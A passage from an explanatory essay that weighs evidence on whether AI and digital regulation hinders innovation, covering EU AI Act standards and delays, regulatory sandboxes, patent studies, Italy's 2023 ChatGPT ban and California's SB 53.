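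The AI Act uses standards for a different purpose. If a firm follows a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard, its product is legally presumed to comply with the law. Such standards could save each firm from working out for itself what "high-risk" duties require in practice. But unlike GSM, which existed before the EU mandated it, these standards were not ready when the EU passed the AI Act.

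The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed waiting until standards and other compliance tools were available. ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* reports that the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates. The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, less than a week before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. High-risk duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery and toys.

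The delay spares firms from complying before they know how. It also prolongs the uncertainty, and firms that prepared early for 2026 gained less than they expected. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's demands are excessive and that the EU has only postponed them.

Industry helps write the standards, and late standards have already postponed the law once. Meyers and de Streel also warn that companies may now work slowly on future standards in the hope of another postponement. Fixed dates reduce this incentive only if companies believe the dates will hold. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*).

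### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, with guidance or relaxed rules. This can help when investors cannot judge a startup's product or predict whether it will be legal.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first regulatory sandbox, for financial technology, in 2015. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms that entered raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000 more, over the next two years. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%.

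The regulator chose 118 promising firms from a larger pool of applicants, so a simple comparison with other startups would exaggerate the effect. Cornelli and colleagues therefore compared firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that the regulator accepted in later rounds. They also compared sandbox firms with similar startups that never entered, and found almost the same increase. Some bias may remain, because the regulator could have noticed strengths that were missing from the researchers' data.

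The increase was largest in the first six months, which suggests that investors treated admission as a sign of quality. Small and young firms gained most. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they had less need of the regulator's advice. The 2023 revision of *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020) adds that admitted firms survived longer and patented more. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found that after one startup joined the sandbox, more startups entered the same industry and the others raised more money, which suggests that the gains did not simply come from competitors.

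This is good evidence that help with rules can increase investment, but it doesn't show that the rules themselves do, because every firm in the comparison faced financial regulation. A sandbox may also work less well as it grows. Each British round took about 25 firms and gave each a case officer, and admission would be a weaker signal to investors if almost any firm could get in. The EU will have to deal with this because the 2026 amendment widens access to AI sandboxes and creates one at EU level, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

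### Predictability

Governments can create uncertainty without passing a law. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. No statute required a licence to release a model, and an executive order that month disclaimed any such requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

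Executives at leading AI companies told Politico that the government's ad hoc control of AI was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). Many in the industry had backed Donald Trump because they expected him to leave AI alone. Their complaint suggests that fewer AI statutes don't necessarily mean less government control. A statute could have set out when officials may withdraw a model, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal.

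Still, the executives were comparing two kinds of control, and they have an interest in the answer. Their remarks do not show that a licensing law would increase innovation compared with no control. Abiri goes much further and says that investment flows towards regulated markets. American venture funding for European startups fell after the GDPR, which is evidence against that as a general rule.

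Predictable rules also don't help a firm if complying with them costs too much. Clearer instructions may leave firms less freedom to find better methods. Meyers and de Streel point out that AI developers who stay outside the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect closer scrutiny, so the code may in effect become a set of detailed rules.

### When a rule pays for itself

In the invented example, a rule costs a firm €0.3 million and delays its product by a year, and the discount rate is 10%. The firm breaks even only if the rule makes the product more valuable, for instance by winning buyers' trust. The value of the €10 million project would have to rise to 1.1 × (10 + 0.3), or €11.33 million, an increase of about 13%, and that of the €1 million project to 1.1 × (1 + 0.3), or €1.43 million, an increase of 43%.

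A smaller benefit is enough to justify a better-designed rule. Published standards might reduce the compliance cost to €50,000, and faster approval might remove the delay.

| Design of the rule | Increase needed, €10 million project | Increase needed, €1 million project |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 13% | 43% |
| No delay | 3% | 30% |
| Compliance cost of €50,000 | 11% | 16% |
| No delay and a cost of €50,000 | 0.5% | 5% |

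Only the strong version of the Porter hypothesis requires firms to reach these figures, since under the weak version a rule can prompt a firm to invent something and still leave it poorer. The 15% rise in funding from the British sandbox cannot go directly into the table, because raising 15% more capital does not make a project 15% more valuable. But small, young firms gained most from that sandbox, so a rule that proves a product's quality might increase the value of an unknown startup's project by a larger percentage than an established firm's.

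## What studies of European rules and AI laws have found

Political arguments about AI rules more often start from a comparison between Europe and the United States than from break-even figures. Because Europe regulates technology more and has fewer leading technology firms, they conclude that its rules must be holding it back. In Paris, Vance told the EU that it was "late to the race" in AI and blamed its digital regulations, according to *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* in The Regulatory Review. Pierre Bentata and Nicolas Bouzou drew a similar lesson in *The Adoption of AI and the Threat to Innovation*, a January 2026 note for the Canadian think tank MEI, and urged Canada not to follow the AI Act.

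### Why Europe has fewer leading technology firms

European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, compared with 73% for American companies, according to *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford thinks digital rules explain little of this gap. The EU had few such rules when Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, yet no European equivalent of Google emerged in those years. The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 shielded platforms much as American law did, and the European Commission did not open its first antitrust investigation into Google until 2010.

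The EU already had a privacy law before the GDPR, the Data Protection Directive of 1995. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whose work Bradford disputes, has argued that strict privacy law contributed to Europe's lag. In a review for Jotwell, he wrote that her claims about timing and enforcement can be countered. The timing does not rule out the 1995 directive as a cause, and newer laws such as the GDPR could still be adding to the lag.

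Bradford blames four other weaknesses. Europe's single market is fragmented, with 24 official languages and different national tax procedures, and in 2015 only 4% of the digital services consumed in the EU crossed a border. Capital is scarce, especially for firms that have outgrown their early funding rounds. Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage founders from taking risks. The EU also recruits too little foreign talent, partly because it has no single visa that lets skilled workers move freely between its countries.

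Digital rules may still have an effect even if these causes matter. Deeper capital markets would help a startup pay a €0.3 million compliance bill, but the startup would still have to pay it. Bradford grants that digital rules can slow innovation and that it is hard to measure how much each of her four causes contributes.

Some of those causes also result from rules. In the late 1970s the United States relaxed limits on what pension funds could invest in, and by some estimates the money entrusted to venture capital funds grew tenfold in the early 1980s. European pension funds still face tight restrictions on such investments. Bradford's account of capital markets is therefore evidence that some rules reduce innovation, though these are financial rules, not digital ones. Digital rules may also reduce the supply of capital, as the fall in American venture funding after the GDPR suggests.

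Bradford is more persuasive about what would have happened without EU laws. Without the GDPR, Europe would still have had 27 national privacy laws, and a startup might find one strict law cheaper to follow than 27 milder ones. This argument holds only where national governments would have legislated anyway.

Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, calls the links between regulation and innovation "relatively feeble" but accepts that rules can burden small companies disproportionately. Meyers and de Streel, however, warn against expecting strict rules to create strong industries. In digital technology, they write, the EU has often exported its rules without producing globally competitive firms.

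### Patents after three European laws

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Slobodan Tomić and Ognjen Dragičević (2026) tested the common inference that it does, using 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They identified the technologies targeted by the GDPR, the AI Act and the Green Deal (a climate package the Commission announced in 2019) and compared average yearly applications for those technologies before and after each measure. They then repeated the comparison with "high-quality" patents only.

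| Increase in patent applications | EU | US | Rest of world | EU, high-quality | US, high-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: privacy and security | 22.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| Green Deal: green technology | 20.2% | 3.2% | 24.7% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| AI Act: core AI methods | 97.9% | 78.6% | 102.3% | 126.7% | 104.9% |

Patents rose in all three fields, and in AI and green technology they rose faster in the EU than in the United States. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the case for deregulation "finds no empirical support".

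The AI figures are too weak to support that conclusion. Tomić and Dragičević date the AI Act to April 2021, when the Commission proposed it, and their data end that year. No firm had duties under the Act in 2021, and much of the research behind that year's applications must have begun before the proposal.

The baseline is an average for 2016 to 2020, so most of the increase may also have come before the proposal. If AI patents had grown steadily by 28% a year in the EU and 23% a year in the United States, with no change in that growth in 2021, the same calculation would give increases of about 97% and 78%, almost exactly the reported figures.

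A rise in patents is also weak evidence that the Act did no harm, because AI patenting is growing quickly in general. If European AI patents would have grown by 120% without the Act, then the Act would have reduced their number by a tenth, even though they would still have grown faster than those in the United States.

The subsidies that came with the AI Act, such as the €43 billion Chips Act, complicate the comparison further. Tomić and Dragičević could not separate the effects of rules and subsidies because the two rose together so closely, so they treat the AI result as the combined effect of both. The GDPR is their clearest test of rules alone because it had no matching subsidy. It is also the only case where the EU fell behind the United States in the full patent count.

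That result reverses among high-quality patents, which increased by 27 percentage points more in the EU than in the US. Tomić and Dragičević think the GDPR discouraged low-value filings while leaving serious research intact. But they count a patent as high-quality if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors from at least three. Inventors in Paris, Brussels and Cologne would meet that test, unlike inventors in Boston, Austin and Seattle. Some of the European increase may therefore reflect more cross-border research rather than better research.

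The privacy patents also cover only computer security and cryptography, which firms may need in order to comply with the GDPR. This count would miss any new app or advertising tool that the law stopped someone from developing. Zarsky says research on the GDPR and innovation is inconclusive, with some studies finding less cutting-edge work but more innovation in fields that help with compliance.

### A synthetic EU

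Tomić and Dragičević also used synthetic control, a method that compares a place with a weighted mix of other places instead of a single one. They chose the weights so that, before the law, the mix matched the EU's patent record as closely as possible. Any gap after the law is the estimated effect. For AI patents, the best match was about 50% United States, 22% United Kingdom, 19% South Korea and 10% Switzerland. In 2021 the EU's AI patent share was 3.8 percentage points above that of the mix.

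To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the calculation for 11 other countries, pretending each time that the country had passed the law. If the AI Act had a clear effect, the EU's gap should stand out. It ranked seventh out of 12, which gives a p-value of 7/12, or 0.583. For the GDPR, the EU's share of privacy patents was 4.6 points below the synthetic one. That gap ranked third, for a p-value of 0.25.

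Neither result is statistically significant, and with only 12 places in the ranking, none could be. Even first place gives a p-value of 1/12, or 0.083, and researchers usually require less than 0.05. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the laws reduced patenting.

### The gap in research spending

The study's most striking figure concerns research spending as a share of the economy, which is higher in the United States than in the EU. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, Tomić and Dragičević estimated how strongly six factors go with research spending. In this kind of analysis, the share of the gap that a factor explains is

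share explained = (effect of the factor × EU–US difference in the factor) ÷ total gap.

The strictness of regulation explained 1.7% of the gap, with a 95% interval from −4.0% to 9.7%. Fragmented capital markets explained 51%, the mix of industries 48% and public research spending 34%. These results support much of Bradford's account.

But the measure of regulation is an OECD index of general product-market rules, such as licensing requirements and state control of firms, so adopting the AI Act might barely change a country's score. The six shares also add up to about 155% because the factors overlap, so the 1.7% is not a separate part of a whole. Public research spending is also part of the total that the model is meant to explain. And if pension rules keep European money out of startups, the model may count their effect under capital markets rather than regulation.

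Research spending did not fall after any of the three laws. After the AI Act was proposed, spending relative to the size of the economy rose by 4.4% in the EU and 10.5% in the United States. The gap between the two had been widening since 2005 and did not widen faster after any of the laws. This is evidence against a large, sudden effect, but it does not rule out a small or gradual one.

The patent records seem to contradict Bradford on talent, but they don't show when an inventor has left Europe. In 2022 European applicants filed about 98 AI patents on work by inventors in the United States, while American applicants filed about 77 on work by inventors in the EU. Tomić and Dragičević see this as evidence against a brain drain. However, the records give the inventor's country of residence, so an engineer who moved from Paris to San Francisco would be counted as an American inventor.

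### Medical devices and startups after the AI Act's announcement

Edmund Graham and Elif Nur Akcan's *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (2026) examined AI medical devices over six years, before and after the Act was announced. It tracked device approvals, new patents and venture funding for AI healthcare companies. It found no lasting, statistically significant change, except that average values in the OECD data differed between EU and non-EU countries.

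This is evidence against the idea that the mere prospect of the AI Act drove device makers out of Europe. It doesn't show what compliance will cost them, because the high-risk duties were postponed and won't apply to AI medical devices until August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Device makers also already had to meet the EU's medical device rules, so they may react less to a new law than software startups that have never dealt with a regulator.

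Data on startups are less favourable to the AI Act. In Crunchbase, a database of companies, the number of new AI startups in the EU fell relative to the United States after April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the Act. Founders may respond to a proposed law because they decide whether to start a company long before they would have to comply. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the investment boom that followed was centred on the United States. A surge in American startups would produce the same relative fall as a decline in European ones. To separate the two, a researcher could compare European startups in high-risk fields, such as hiring software, with European AI startups that the Act barely affects.

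### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, a rare case of a regulator suddenly withdrawing an AI product. It lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Neighbouring countries kept access, so researchers could compare Italians with people elsewhere.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT affected programmers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. An early draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and has quite different results. Experienced programmers'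 overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to record any output during the first two working days of the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong. But they compared only four working days before the ban with four after it, and many software tasks take longer than that.

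*Beyond Code* (Sardar Bonabi, Sarah Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. It found that losing access to ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. The longer period makes this the better estimate of the effect of Italy's ban, but the study measures activity, such as the number of code changes, rather than the value of the software.

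Share prices suggest a much greater loss. Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting professor at Washington University in St. Louis, and his colleagues found that Italian firms in the industries most exposed to generative AI returned 8.7% less than similar European stocks during the ban. Newer and smaller Italian firms did about 7% worse than larger, established ones, according to Savat's *A cautionary tale* (2023).

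A month without ChatGPT can hardly explain a fall of 8.7%, because a company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors must have feared longer or wider restrictions, or something else lowered these share prices. The team's later paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, makes a more direct comparison between Italian analysts and foreign analysts covering the same firms, and finds that the Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban.

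The ban clearly interrupted the use of a new product, but it is weak evidence about laws that let firms sell a product but require them to document or test it. The figures are also a poor guide to the effects of a ban today, because coding tools are much better than they were in 2023 and programmers rely on them far more.

### California since SB 53

SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. The continued growth of California's AI industry does not prove that the law did no harm, as its supporters might claim, because the industry might have grown faster without it. Suppose AI investment in the state rose by 50% in the law's first year. The law reduced that investment by about 3% if it would otherwise have risen by 55%, but increased it if it would otherwise have risen by 45%.

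Comparing California with Texas would not solve this. The largest developers sell the same models across the country, so a safety protocol written for California also affects what they do in Texas. Most of the law's duties fall on a few companies, and one company's decision to build a data centre could outweigh any effect on the others. Many of them already published similar documents, so the law's effect is probably small and hard to detect in a boom.

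The dispute over preemption makes the comparison even harder, because the White House moved against state AI laws only weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anna Vinals Musquera and Scott Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, argue that the European evidence on regulation is mixed, but that uncertainty more consistently discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. If investment in California had slowed in 2026, doubt about whether the law would survive might have contributed as much as the law itself.

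Developers' records would be more informative than data on statewide growth. They could show how many hours staff spent on the required reports, whether that work delayed a release, and whether a company ended a model's training early to stay below the law's computing threshold.
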